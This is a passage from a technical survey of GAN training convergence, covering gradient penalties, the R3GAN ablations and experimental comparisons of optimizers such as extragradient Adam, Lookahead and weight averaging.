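Because of these lower bounds, a proof that GAN training converges efficiently can't rely only on smoothness and a well-designed update rule. It has to use some property of GANs, such as how the discriminator behaves once the generator matches the data.

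## Gradient penalties in GANs: local proofs and ablations

Even when a generator matches the data exactly, the discriminator may still have a slope there, so its output changes if a sample moves slightly. The generator then follows this slope away from the data. A gradient penalty penalizes the discriminator for steep slopes. This changes the game but not the update rule, so training can still use ordinary GDA.

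### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this problem to two numbers, θ and ψ. All real data are at 0, and the generator always outputs the single point θ. The discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, where ψ is its slope and x is a sample, not the minimizing player's weights. A positive score means that the discriminator rates the point as more likely generated than real.

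With scores in place of probabilities, the original GAN objective is

E[f(D(G(noise)))] + E[f(−D(real sample))],  with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

In the two-parameter GAN, the real point always scores 0, so the objective is f(ψθ) plus a constant, and the flow is

dθ/dt = −f'(ψθ)ψ,  dψ/dt = f'(ψθ)θ.

This is the flow for xy with both velocities multiplied by the same positive factor, f'(ψθ). The players therefore follow circles around the solution, θ = ψ = 0. Since f'(0) = ½, the eigenvalues there are ±i/2, which are purely imaginary.

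Suppose the generated point starts at 1 and the slope at 0. The discriminator raises the slope, which moves the generated point towards the data at 0. When the point gets there, the slope is at its maximum of 1, so the point overshoots. The slope starts to fall only once the point is on the other side.

As in the game xy, a faster discriminator doesn't help, because the discriminator has no best response unless θ is 0. Mescheder and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

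The non-saturating loss helps only a little. Its eigenvalues are also ±i/2, but the nonlinear terms make the flow converge, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks like 1/√t. Going from distance 0.1 to 0.01 takes more than 6,000 laps. Simultaneous GDA with a small step size h doesn't converge. It keeps circling at a distance of about √(2h), where its outward drift balances the damping.

The penalty known as R1 is

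(g/2) E[‖slope of D at a real sample‖²],

where g is its weight and the discriminator subtracts it from its payoff. R2 is the same average over generated samples. A linear discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so in this example both penalties equal (g/2)ψ². They add −gψ to the discriminator's velocity, and the eigenvalues become

−g/2 ± √(g²/4 − ¼).

For g between 0 and 1, the real part is −g/2 and the players spiral inwards. At g = 1, the square root is zero and the oscillation stops.

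| Weight g | Eigenvalues | Largest step size for simultaneous GDA | Time for the flow to halve the distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | no step works | never |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | 0.4 | 14 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 0.2 | 28 |

Convergence is slow again at g = 10 because the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets hardly any gradient.

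The gradient penalty doesn't move the solution, because the discriminator's slope is already zero there, whereas adding curvature in the players' weights, as Grimmer and colleagues did, generally moves it.

### Why overlap between real and generated data matters

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that a GAN without a penalty can converge exponentially if it starts close enough to the solution. Their proof assumes that every generator near the solution has the same support as the data, meaning its samples cover exactly the same region. This assumption fails in the two-parameter GAN, where the generated point misses the data whenever θ isn't 0, so the results don't conflict.

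The Jacobian at the solution shows why the assumption matters. The generator's own block is zero, because all generators are equally good against a discriminator that scores every sample 0. All of the damping must therefore come from the discriminator's block, which is

2f''(0) E[∇D ∇D'].

Here the column vector ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the discriminator's weights, ∇D' is its transpose, and the average is over real data. For the logistic loss above, f''(0) = −¼. The loss therefore damps a change in the weights only if that change affects the scores of real samples. In the two-parameter GAN, the discriminator scores the real point 0 whatever its slope, so the loss provides no damping.

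Another small example from Nagarajan and Kolter does have damping. The real data are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies uniform noise from the same interval by a, and the discriminator's score is wx². Changing w now changes the scores of real samples, and the eigenvalues at the solution are about −0.05 ± 0.33i. (The supports differ slightly whenever a isn't 1, so exact overlap is sufficient but not necessary.)

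Photographs are probably more like the two-parameter GAN, because they seem to lie on or near a surface in the space of pixel values. A discriminator can have a slope perpendicular to that surface without changing the score of any photograph. A little thickness in the data adds some damping, but the eigenvalues remain very close to the imaginary axis. Mescheder and colleagues point out that this fits the eigenvalues that *The Numerics of GANs* found for a ring of narrow Gaussian clusters.

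### Wasserstein GANs and one-centred penalties

Wasserstein GANs, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, use f(t) = t and cap the discriminator's slope. A linear f has no curvature, so the damping is zero even if real and generated data overlap. In the uniform example, the flow then conserves w² + a²/2 − log a, and the players follow closed orbits around the solution.

In the two-parameter GAN, suppose the discriminator's slope must stay between −1 and 1. Its best response is 1 if θ is positive and −1 if θ is negative, so the best response jumps at the solution, θ = 0. A discriminator that takes a fixed number of gradient steps can't make this jump. While the slope is inside the limits, the gradient flow is the same as for the objective xy, and the players circle the solution.

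Gulrajani and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty in 2017, in a version called WGAN-GP. Its penalty is one-centred, meaning that it pushes the size of the slope towards 1 instead of 0. In the two-parameter GAN, it equals (g/2)(|ψ| − 1)², so for a positive slope

dψ/dt = θ + g(1 − ψ).

When ψ is just above 0, this is about θ + g. The slope can therefore turn negative only after the generated point has overshot the data by more than g, so a stronger penalty delays the correction. With a weak penalty, averaging over a lap gives an attracting limit cycle of radius about 4/π, or 1.27.

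Mescheder and colleagues proved that neither version converges to the solution in general, for any fixed learning rate and any fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. Their result leaves open whether keeping the discriminator exactly optimal would restore convergence. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, which suggests that a GAN can produce good samples without converging to its equilibrium.

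### Instance noise

Another way to create overlap is to add independent Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples before the discriminator sees them. In the two-parameter GAN, noisy real points fall on both sides of 0, so a nonzero slope gives some of them the wrong score. With noise of variance σ², the eigenvalues become

−σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − ¼).

These are the eigenvalues for a gradient penalty with weight g = σ²/2, so the oscillation stops at σ² = 2. This equivalence is expected, because Roth and colleagues had derived a zero-centred penalty in 2017 as an approximation to instance noise, and R1 and R2 are simplified versions of it. However, the damping from noise depends on the curvature of f, so noise adds no damping to a Wasserstein GAN, whereas R1 does.

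### The local convergence theorem

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result for R1 and R2 to general GANs. They assume the following:

- Some generator weights reproduce the data distribution exactly, and some discriminator weights give a score of 0 everywhere in a neighbourhood of the data.
- The loss satisfies f'(0) ≠ 0 and f''(0) < 0.
- Near the solution, the weights that represent equally good generators form a smooth surface, as do those for the discriminator. Moving the discriminator's weights off their surface changes its scores or slopes on real data to first order.
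- The discriminator is expressive enough to detect any small departure of the generator from the data distribution.

Both simultaneous and alternating GDA converge exponentially to the set of solutions if the players start close enough to a solution and the learning rates are small enough. The supports of the data and generator distributions don't have to overlap.

In the proof, the penalty adds a second damping term to the discriminator's block of the Jacobian. The original term damps weight changes that affect the scores of real samples, and the new term damps those that affect the slope of the score at those samples. By assumption, a change that affects neither gives an equally good discriminator, so it needs no damping. The generator has no damping but doesn't need any, as in the earlier game where only one player has curvature.

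The theorem gives no size for the neighbourhood in which it applies. It also assumes plain GDA with exact gradients.

In experiments with two-dimensional data, Mescheder and colleagues found that R1 and R2 did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. The discriminator ended up flat around the data, as it is at the equilibrium in the theorem. On images, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse. R1 alone trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024.

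### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined both penalties with a different loss to build a simple modern GAN called R3GAN. With the classic loss, the discriminator scores real and generated samples separately. A single boundary may be enough to separate the two groups, so the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just across it, even if they cover only some of the data. The relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018, compares samples in pairs:

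E[f(D(G(noise)) − D(real sample))].

This loss requires a generated sample to look realistic relative to many different real ones. Sun and colleagues proved in 2020 that it has no local minima in which the generator misses part of the data, whereas the classic loss has exponentially many.

The absence of bad minima doesn't stop the players from cycling. In the two-parameter GAN, the discriminator gives the real point a score of 0, so the relativistic objective is f(ψθ). This differs from the classic objective only by a constant, so the players follow the same circles. Huang and colleagues use this example to prove that training with the relativistic loss doesn't always converge without a gradient penalty. They also prove local convergence with R1 or R2 by adapting the theorem of Mescheder and colleagues. The main change is that the discriminator may give the real data any constant score,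 because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

They tested the loss and the penalties separately on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits. There are 1,000 possible combinations, or modes, and a digit classifier can count how many the generator produces. The generator and discriminator were both small and had no normalization layers. The last column of the table measures how unevenly the generator covers the modes, with 0 meaning perfectly even coverage.

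| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence from uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | training diverged | – |

In these runs, adding R2 stabilized training, and the relativistic loss improved coverage. The table has no row for R2 alone, so it doesn't show whether both penalties are necessary. Huang and colleagues didn't report how much results varied between runs, although the gap in coverage is large.

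Training with R1 alone failed even though the local theorem covers both of these setups. Varying the weight of R1 from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent divergence with the relativistic loss. Huang and colleagues explain that the theorem applies only near the solution, and training is very unlikely to start there. When generated samples are still far from the data, a powerful discriminator can be flat at every real sample and extremely steep at the generated ones. They observed that the slope at generated samples, which R2 penalizes directly, exploded whenever training diverged.

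R1 can be zero even when the discriminator is steep at the generated samples. This problem doesn't show up in the local analysis, because at the solution the generated samples coincide with the real ones, and R1 and R2 add the same damping. It doesn't show up in the two-parameter GAN away from the solution either, because a linear discriminator has the same slope everywhere. If the score is ψx² instead, the slope at the real point, x = 0, is always 0, so R1 is zero for every ψ. But the slope at the generated point, x = θ, is 2ψθ, which can be arbitrarily large.

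However, R1 alone worked for Mescheder and colleagues, and for a simplified version of the image generator StyleGAN2 that Huang and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. The neighbourhood in which R1 is enough, or the chance of reaching it, probably depends on the networks and the data.

Gradient penalties take a lot of computation, so StyleGAN2 applies its penalty only once every several batches. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight batches, image quality fell slightly on faces and CIFAR-10 photographs, but training failed completely on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional problems.

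### Separating the loss from the architecture

R3GAN's best-known result is a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75 on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. To show where the improvement came from, Huang and colleagues changed StyleGAN2 into R3GAN in steps, training each version on five million images.

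| Version | Change from the previous version | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | original StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| B | remove StyleGAN2's special features, keep R1 | 12.46 |
| C | use the relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| D | use modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| E | use wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss and penalties reduced the FID by 0.81 and the architecture reduced it by 4.60, about 85% of the improvement from B to E. Some of the architecture's effect may come from size, since the generator grew from 18.9 million to 23.4 million parameters between C and D.

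With the same amount of training, the final version is only 0.47 better than StyleGAN2. The score of 2.75 comes from training the same architecture on 200 million images with tuned settings, so the improvement over 3.78 is not due to the loss alone.

The loss may still have helped indirectly. Huang and colleagues argue that its stability let them drop StyleGAN2's tricks and improve the networks. The StackedMNIST failures give this some support. But the team didn't train the new architecture with the old loss on faces, so it is unclear whether that combination would have failed.

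### Later tests and alternatives

The local theorem holds for any positive penalty weight, but the choice of weight matters a lot in practice. Huang and colleagues lowered it during training, from 150 to 15 on FFHQ-256 and from 0.05 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10. They started with a high weight because the real and generated distributions are far apart early in training, and a strong penalty smooths both.

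Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, found that the FFHQ-256 schedule worked badly on about 3,600 images of human embryos, with an FID of about 259. They reached 36 with a penalty weight that rose from 5 to 40 instead, but they also trained for longer and changed other settings. When the schedules were otherwise similar, the effect was smaller, with an FID of 70 for a falling weight, 66.7 for a constant weight and 60 for a rising weight. They argue that a discriminator trained on so few images overfits late in training, which is when it needs the strongest penalty.

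Stable training also doesn't guarantee a useful model. He (2026), in *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?*, adapted R3GAN to fill in missing values in weather, electricity and air-quality records. Training was stable, but when the model started from simple linear interpolation, the change in error ranged from a 3.0% increase to a 1.1% decrease across eight runs. The runs used different settings, and He didn't train a version without the discriminator, so the results don't show whether the adversarial part was harmful or just ineffective.

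Papers from 2026 still combine the relativistic loss with both penalties. For example, *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) uses this combination to help synthesize medical scans, and *AgentGarten* (2026) keeps most of the discriminator fixed, which reduces the computation needed to calculate both penalties exactly.

Damping can also come from a penalty on the generator. Many GANs already keep a moving average of the generator's weights for producing final samples. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) penalizes the difference between the current generator's images and those of the averaged generator. This resembles smoothed GDA, except that the penalty acts on the images and not directly on the weights.

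In the two-parameter GAN, the average adds a third variable, φ, with dφ/dt = r(θ − φ), and the generator's velocity gains the term −α(θ − φ). Nowinowski and Krawiec proved that the flow converges locally for every α > 0 and r > 0. Convergence is slow, however, when r is very small or very large. If r is very small, the last part of the error shrinks only at about rate r, and if r is very large, φ stays so close to θ that the damping almost disappears.

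On FFHQ-256, their method improved ProjectedGAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15, and all nine combinations of penalty weight and averaging speed they tried beat the original. But for StyleNAT, a transformer-based GAN, the final FID was worse with the method (2.27) than without it (2.17), even though the method had been ahead earlier in training.

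## GAN experiments and measurements: do the changed updates help?

A gradient penalty changes the game between the generator and the discriminator, while most of the other remedies change only the update rule. Researchers tested many of these changed updates on GANs between 2017 and 2020. Nearly every method beat its baseline in the paper that introduced it. In later comparisons, the gains varied with the networks and the data, and some disappeared once the experimenters averaged the generator's weights.

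### What the image scores measure

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and judge the generator by one of two numbers. The Inception score comes from a network that classifies photographs. For each generated image, the network returns a probability for every label, and the score is

exp(average over images of KL(label probabilities for the image ‖ average label probabilities)),

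where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The score is high if the network is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. Its lowest possible value is 1, and higher is better. It doesn't use any real images.

Heusel and colleagues introduced the FID in the same paper as their GAN convergence theorem. It compares the internal features that the network computes for generated and real images. If m and C are the mean and covariance of the features of generated images, and m_r and C_r are those of real images, the FID is

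‖m − m_r‖² + trace(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^(1/2)).

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

A low FID isn't evidence that the generator and discriminator are close to a solution, because neither FID nor the Inception Score takes the discriminator into account. The generator could cycle forever through weights that all produce good images, or converge to a stationary point where it produces bad ones.

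Nearly all of these experiments use Adam, which also makes the results harder to interpret. Adam's averaging of past gradients is a form of positive momentum, which pushes the players outwards on the objective xy, and its rescaling keeps steps from shrinking in proportion to the gradient near a solution. The theorems for extragradient and optimistic GDA cover neither feature, so comparing Adam with optimistic Adam can show whether the change helps in practice but doesn't test the theorems. Tuning is another problem, because an extra parameter gives a method's developers more chances to find a setting that works.

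### Separate learning rates and consensus optimization

Heusel and colleagues compared separate learning rates with a single shared rate, running each setting eight times on image data. They used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP, the Wasserstein GAN with a one-centred gradient penalty. The table shows some of the results. The bedroom images come from the LSUN dataset.

| GAN and data | Discriminator's rate divided by generator's | FID, separate rates | FID, shared rate |
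|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, celebrity faces | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates for the discriminator and generator gave better results than a shared rate every time, and all the shared-rate DCGAN runs on faces and bedrooms eventually diverged. But the theorem requires the discriminator to become much faster than the generator, and in the DCGAN experiments the discriminator had the smaller learning rate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, since the learning rate alone doesn't determine how fast a network changes.

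Even the WGAN-GP runs don't clearly test a faster discriminator. The baseline took five discriminator steps per generator step, at the same learning rate for both networks. The new version took one discriminator step at three times the generator's rate, so the discriminator's learning rates added up to less per generator step than in the baseline. The experiments are good evidence for tuning the two rates separately, but weak evidence for the theorem's explanation.

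The paper's toy example has a similar limitation. On f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²), learning rates of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y worked better than equal rates. At the saddle point, f curves 100 times as strongly in x as in y, so these rates shrink both coordinates by about 2% per step. The mixed second derivative there is zero, so the players don't rotate. The example shows the benefit of matching each learning rate to the curvature, which would also help in ordinary minimization.

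Later results support tuning the two learning rates separately, but not any particular ratio. Heusel and colleagues themselves found no difference on BEGAN, a GAN that already balances the two players' losses. Gidel and colleagues searched extensively for good Adam settings on CIFAR-10. They chose a discriminator rate ten times the generator's for a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights and for WGAN-GP with a deeper network, but equal rates for WGAN-GP with DCGAN networks.

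There is less evidence for consensus optimization, which adds descent on the squared gradient norm. Mescheder and colleagues first tried it on the ring of eight Gaussian clusters. The generator jumped between clusters with plain simultaneous updates, but converged smoothly to the whole ring with consensus optimization. The measured eigenvalues also moved away from the imaginary axis, as the theory predicts.

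In a CIFAR-10 experiment on a DCGAN-like network with three convolutional layers, consensus optimization reached a slightly higher final Inception score than alternating updates, and the advantage grew with a fourth layer. Both players' losses stayed almost constant under consensus optimization but fluctuated strongly under alternating updates. However, only the alternating-update baseline used batch normalization, which rescales activations within each batch, so the comparison changed both the update rule and the normalization.

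Mescheder and colleagues also found that the method became less stable in deeper networks, which they attributed to gradients of very different sizes. In their 2018 paper on GAN convergence, they warned that the method could create spurious points of attraction and recommended simple gradient penalties instead.

### Optimistic and extragradient Adam

Daskalakis and colleagues tested optimistic updates on a problem where the true distribution is known. They generated 40,000 short DNA sequences from a fixed probability table, trained Wasserstein GANs on them, and measured the KL divergence between the generated and true distributions. They ran each combination of optimizer and learning rate 50 times. Optimistic updates without Adam did best when they selected the model with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, but optimistic Adam did best when they used the model from the last epoch.

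This experiment is more informative than most image experiments because it measures the error in the distribution directly, and its 50 runs show how much the results vary by chance. But the sequences were only six letters long, so the problem was far easier than generating images.

Optimistic updates worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. This fits the theory behind them, because a player's prediction of its next gradient is less accurate if the opponent takes five steps in the meantime.

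On CIFAR-10, Daskalakis and colleagues compared optimistic Adam with ordinary Adam over 35 runs. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step reached a higher Inception score than Adam with one or five. Every method used the same learning rate, taken from earlier work on WGAN-GP, so better tuning might have changed the ranking.

Gidel and colleagues ran that test in 2018, tuning each optimizer separately and doing five runs of 500,000 generator updates. They also introduced extragradient Adam, which uses Adam for both the trial step and the real one. The table gives the best scores without weight averaging. ResNet is a deeper network with shortcut connections.

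| Optimizer | Inception score, clipped WGAN (DCGAN) | Inception score, WGAN-GP (ResNet) | FID, WGAN-GP (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 | 7.51 | 23.74 |
| Alternating Adam, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 7.57 | 21.65 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 18.88 |
| Extragradient Adam | 6.38 | 7.90 | 19.42 |

Optimistic Adam did worse than simultaneous Adam on the first GAN but clearly better on the second. Extragradient Adam beat both baselines on both GANs. In a third experiment, with DCGAN networks and the WGAN-GP loss, extragradient Adam lost its advantage, scoring 6.22 compared with 6.25 for alternating Adam. Uniform averaging of the weights raised the scores to 6.35 and 6.51, respectively.

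Extragradient Adam still had practical advantages in that third experiment. It trained faster in wall-clock time, because the baseline needed five discriminator steps for each generator step. Its results also depended less on the learning rate, which may be more useful than a small improvement in the best score, since most users can't run an extensive search.

Other results are just as mixed. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* reports that adding an extragradient step stabilized Adam on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. Without the step, performance fell noticeably as training went on. In *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent Min-Max Optimization Algorithm* (2020), optimistic training gave much lower Inception scores and visibly worse images than the paper's own method, whose mean score of 4.68 was only slightly above GDA's 4.51. All of these scores are low for CIFAR-10, so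 the comparison may not hold for better networks.

The evidence is weakest for negative momentum. Gidel and colleagues trained ResNet GANs on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST over a grid of learning rates and momentum values. Negative momentum generally gave higher Inception scores and better-looking samples, but each cell of the grid was a single configuration, and they reported no FID. They also varied only the discriminator's momentum and kept the generator's at +0.5, a combination their theorem for bilinear games doesn't cover. They explain the improvement by saying that negative momentum slows the discriminator and lets more gradient reach the generator, which is different from damping a rotation.

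Successful GAN papers gradually moved towards lower momentum, and several used none. Practitioners therefore arrived by trial and error at part of what the theory implies.

### Reducing noise and looking ahead

Extragradient has trouble with noisy gradients on bilinear games, where the noise keeps the players from settling even if the steps shrink. Chavdarova and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, attacked the noise directly. Their method, SVRE, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and computes the gradient there on the entire dataset. For each new batch, it then uses

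batch gradient now − batch gradient at the snapshot + full gradient at the snapshot.

When the current weights are close to the snapshot, the first two terms share most of their random error, so it largely cancels. Of the stochastic methods tested on a bilinear game with 100 variables per player, only SVRE and its variants converged.

On GANs, SVRE improved stability more than image quality. Extragradient Adam collapsed in every run with the deeper ResNet architecture, after first producing good images. SVRE, run with a constant step size and without Adam, never collapsed. But its best FID on CIFAR-10 was 23.56, worse than 18.65 for extragradient Adam and 21.70 for alternating Adam. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did slightly better than both.

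Chavdarova and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result, 16.77, by training with extragradient Adam, going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, and continuing with SVRE. The result suggests that Adam makes good early progress and that noise matters more later. However, one pass over the data with SVRE takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary stochastic gradients.

A cheaper method came the following year, in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020), also by Chavdarova and colleagues. Lookahead-minmax runs an ordinary optimizer for k steps and then moves both players back towards where they started:

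new point = old point + α(point after k steps − old point).

If the players are moving around a circle, the line between two points on it passes closer to the centre. On xy with two steps of simultaneous GDA, each of size h, the squared distance changes by the factor

(1 − αh²)² + 4α²h²,

which is below 1 if α is less than 2/(4 + h²). Moving back is therefore enough to make simultaneous GDA converge.

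Longer runs work even better at the right length. With h = 0.1, 31 steps take the players about halfway around the circle. Moving back halfway, with α = 0.5, then leaves them at 9% of their original distance from the solution. After 63 steps, they have completed a full lap and drifted outward, so moving back halfway still leaves them 18% farther from the solution than when they started. In a GAN, different combinations of weights can rotate at different speeds, so a single k can't suit them all. Chavdarova and colleagues also tried a nested version that moves back at two different intervals.

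Lookahead gave a lower FID than alternating Adam on all four datasets tested, with five runs each. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the FID from 21.37 to 16.74, and the standard deviation between runs from 1.60 to 0.46. Extragradient Adam reached 18.49 but needed twice the computation per iteration. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32, extragradient Adam barely improved on alternating Adam (15.48 compared with 15.63), while Lookahead reached 14.37.

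Their best single CIFAR-10 FID, 12.19, was also lower than the 14.73 published for BigGAN, a model with about 30 times as many parameters. But the networks and training setups differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Lookahead. In 2020, Karras and colleagues reached an FID below 3 on CIFAR-10 by adding data augmentation to StyleGAN2, with ordinary Adam. Architecture and data handling therefore improved FID much more than any of the changed updates had.

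### Averaging the generator's weights

Many GAN developers train with the current weights but generate images with a running average of them. After each step, the average a moves slightly towards the current weights x:

a⁺ = βa + (1 − β)x,

where β is often 0.999 or 0.9999. This is called an exponential moving average, because the influence of old weights fades exponentially.

On xy, the average doesn't converge if the players keep circling. It circles too, but on a smaller loop. If the players turn by a small angle ω per step, the average's distance from the solution is smaller than theirs by a factor of about

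(1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + ω²).

With β = 0.999 and ω = 0.1, the averaged loop is only 1% as large as the original. With ω = 0.001, it is still 71% as large, because a lap takes about 6,300 steps and the average mostly covers the last thousand. A running average therefore shrinks fast oscillations much more than slow ones. The average has no effect on training, so the players themselves keep moving exactly as before.

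Yazıcı and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* that the loop vanishes as β approaches 1 in simple bilinear games. They also found that averaging improved image scores across several datasets and GAN losses. The gain is somewhat surprising because averaging network weights has no general justification. Running averages probably work because they combine recent weights, which tend to be similar.

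A uniform average over the whole run is less reliable. In the ResNet experiments by Gidel and colleagues, it raised the Inception score for all five optimizers but made the FID worse for three of them. They noticed that the images were blurrier and suggested that FID is more sensitive to blur than the Inception score is. The running average improved the FID for all five optimizers.

Averaging the weights also gives a stronger baseline to compare the changed updates against. The table shows the mean FID from the Lookahead experiments, first for the current weights and then for their running average. Scores on different datasets aren't comparable.

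| Data | Alternating Adam | Extragradient Adam | Lookahead with alternating Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.37 → 16.92 | 18.49 → 15.47 | 16.74 → 13.98 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 15.63 → 14.16 | 15.48 → 14.15 | 14.37 → 13.06 |
| SVHN | 7.84 → 6.83 | 4.08 → 3.22 | 3.87 → 3.28 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.094 → 0.031 | 0.094 → 0.032 | 0.053 → 0.029 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging alone helped about as much as Lookahead alone, at almost no cost. Lookahead's remaining advantage was 2.94 points, down from 4.63. On MNIST, where the baseline was already stable, averaging removed nearly all of it. Extragradient's advantage on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.88 to 1.45, which is less than the variation between runs. (In the ResNet experiments by Gidel and colleagues, by contrast, its advantage over alternating Adam grew with averaging.)

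Averaging can't fix a run that diverges. On SVHN, the running average for alternating Adam had a standard deviation of 2.88, against 0.09 for each of the other two methods. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* reports that the baseline's weights sometimes diverged so early that averaging made no difference. A changed update has a clear advantage here because it affects the training path itself. Averaging and Lookahead also work well together. Averaging only the points that Lookahead reaches after moving back lowered the CIFAR-10 score further, to 12.67.

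### Measured rotation and curvature

Measurements of the gradients and second derivatives give direct evidence of whether GANs rotate during training and whether a changed update reduces the rotation. Image scores can't show either of these.

The simplest case is the one-layer GAN of Grimmer and colleagues. With a step size of 0.2, simultaneous GDA spiralled outwards, alternating GDA cycled, and extragradient converged to a stationary point near the origin. Other batch sizes gave the same general pattern. The three methods behaved as they do on xy, even with real photographs as data, but the networks were far simpler than any practical GAN.

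Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) studied larger networks in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They drew a straight line through weight space from a point early in training to one near the end. At each point on the line, they computed what they called the path-angle, which is the angle between the line and the direction in which both players' gradients together would move the weights.

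Suppose the line runs to a solution and continues a little beyond it. With pure attraction, the gradient step points forward along the line before the solution and backward after it, so the cosine of the angle between the step and the line jumps from 1 to −1. With pure rotation, the step is perpendicular to the line and the cosine is 0. In practice, the line usually misses the centre of rotation slightly. The rotating steps then point partly along the line where it passes closest to the centre, so the cosine has a bump there. A bump together with a change of sign indicates both rotation and attraction.

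Berard and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP, using Adam and extragradient Adam. They found significant rotation around the points where training ended. This supports the premise of the changed updates, at least for networks of this size. It isn't evidence that the players cycle forever, since they can rotate around a point while converging to it.

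They also examined the curvature of each player's loss at the end of training. The generator's loss curved downwards in some directions of its own weights, so the generator could have reduced its loss by changing those weights while the discriminator stayed fixed. The generator was therefore not at a local Nash equilibrium, where its loss would not curve downwards in any direction. Training had nevertheless reached a stable point, and the images were good.

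Their small example shows how this can happen. The generator has two weights, u and v, the discriminator has one, w, and both players minimize their own losses:

generator: (v − wu − 1)² − ½(u + wv − 1)²,
discriminator: w(5u + 4v − 9).

At u = v = 1 and w = 0, both gradients are zero. With w fixed at 0, the generator's loss is (v − 1)² − ½(u − 1)², so moving u in either direction would lower it. But when u moves, the discriminator changes w, which rotates the downhill direction and brings the generator back. The eigenvalues of the flow are about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so nearby trajectories spiral into the point. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays at the centre of a saddle because the saddle rotates quickly enough.

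The finding fits the theory of local minmax points, where x is optimal only when y's response is taken into account. It doesn't show that GANs reach such points, because that would require a separate test of the discriminator's response, and many of these losses aren't zero-sum. It does suggest that distance to a Nash equilibrium is the wrong way to judge a GAN, even if that distance could be measured.

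Chavdarova and colleagues made a related measurement for Lookahead on MNIST. After 100,000 iterations, the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian showed no rotation. But the final points weren't stable stationary points, and they thought gradient noise might be the reason. This is some evidence that Lookahead reduces rotation as intended, but not that it finds a solution.

### Collapse in large GANs

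*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) showed that scale alone could greatly improve image quality. Its model, BigGAN, reached an FID of 8.7 on ImageNet at 128 × 128, compared with 18.65 for the previous best model in the comparison, but its training eventually collapsed. The paper traced the instability to the interaction between the two networks rather than to either one alone. Keeping both networks well conditioned was necessary for training but didn't prevent the collapse.

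They got better final images by relaxing these constraints and accepting that training would collapse late, when the model was already good. In terms of the convergence theorems, they used a good earlier iterate and did not require the last one to converge. Extragradient Adam on CIFAR-10 involved the same compromise. It eventually collapsed, but its best images before then were better than any that SVRE produced when trained from scratch.

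This weakens the practical case for last-iterate convergence, because anyone who measures FID during training can save the best checkpoint and ignore what happens afterwards. A more stable update is still useful if it delays the collapse long enough for the images to improve further, as in the experiment that continued from a checkpoint with SVRE. It also avoids restarts, which take a lot of compute for large models.

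### Adversarial distillation of diffusion models

Much of today's adversarial training involves diffusion models. A diffusion model turns noise into an image or video by gradually removing the noise, often in dozens of steps. Distillation trains a student model to do the same in one or a few steps. Students trained only to imitate the original model's output tend to produce blurry results, so developers often add a discriminator.

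The student usually starts from the weights of the original diffusion model, so its samples start much closer to real data than those of a GAN trained from scratch. This should reduce the early problems that made R1 alone fail for R3GAN. But having samples close to real data doesn't guarantee that both players' weights are near a solution, so the local convergence theorems still may not apply.

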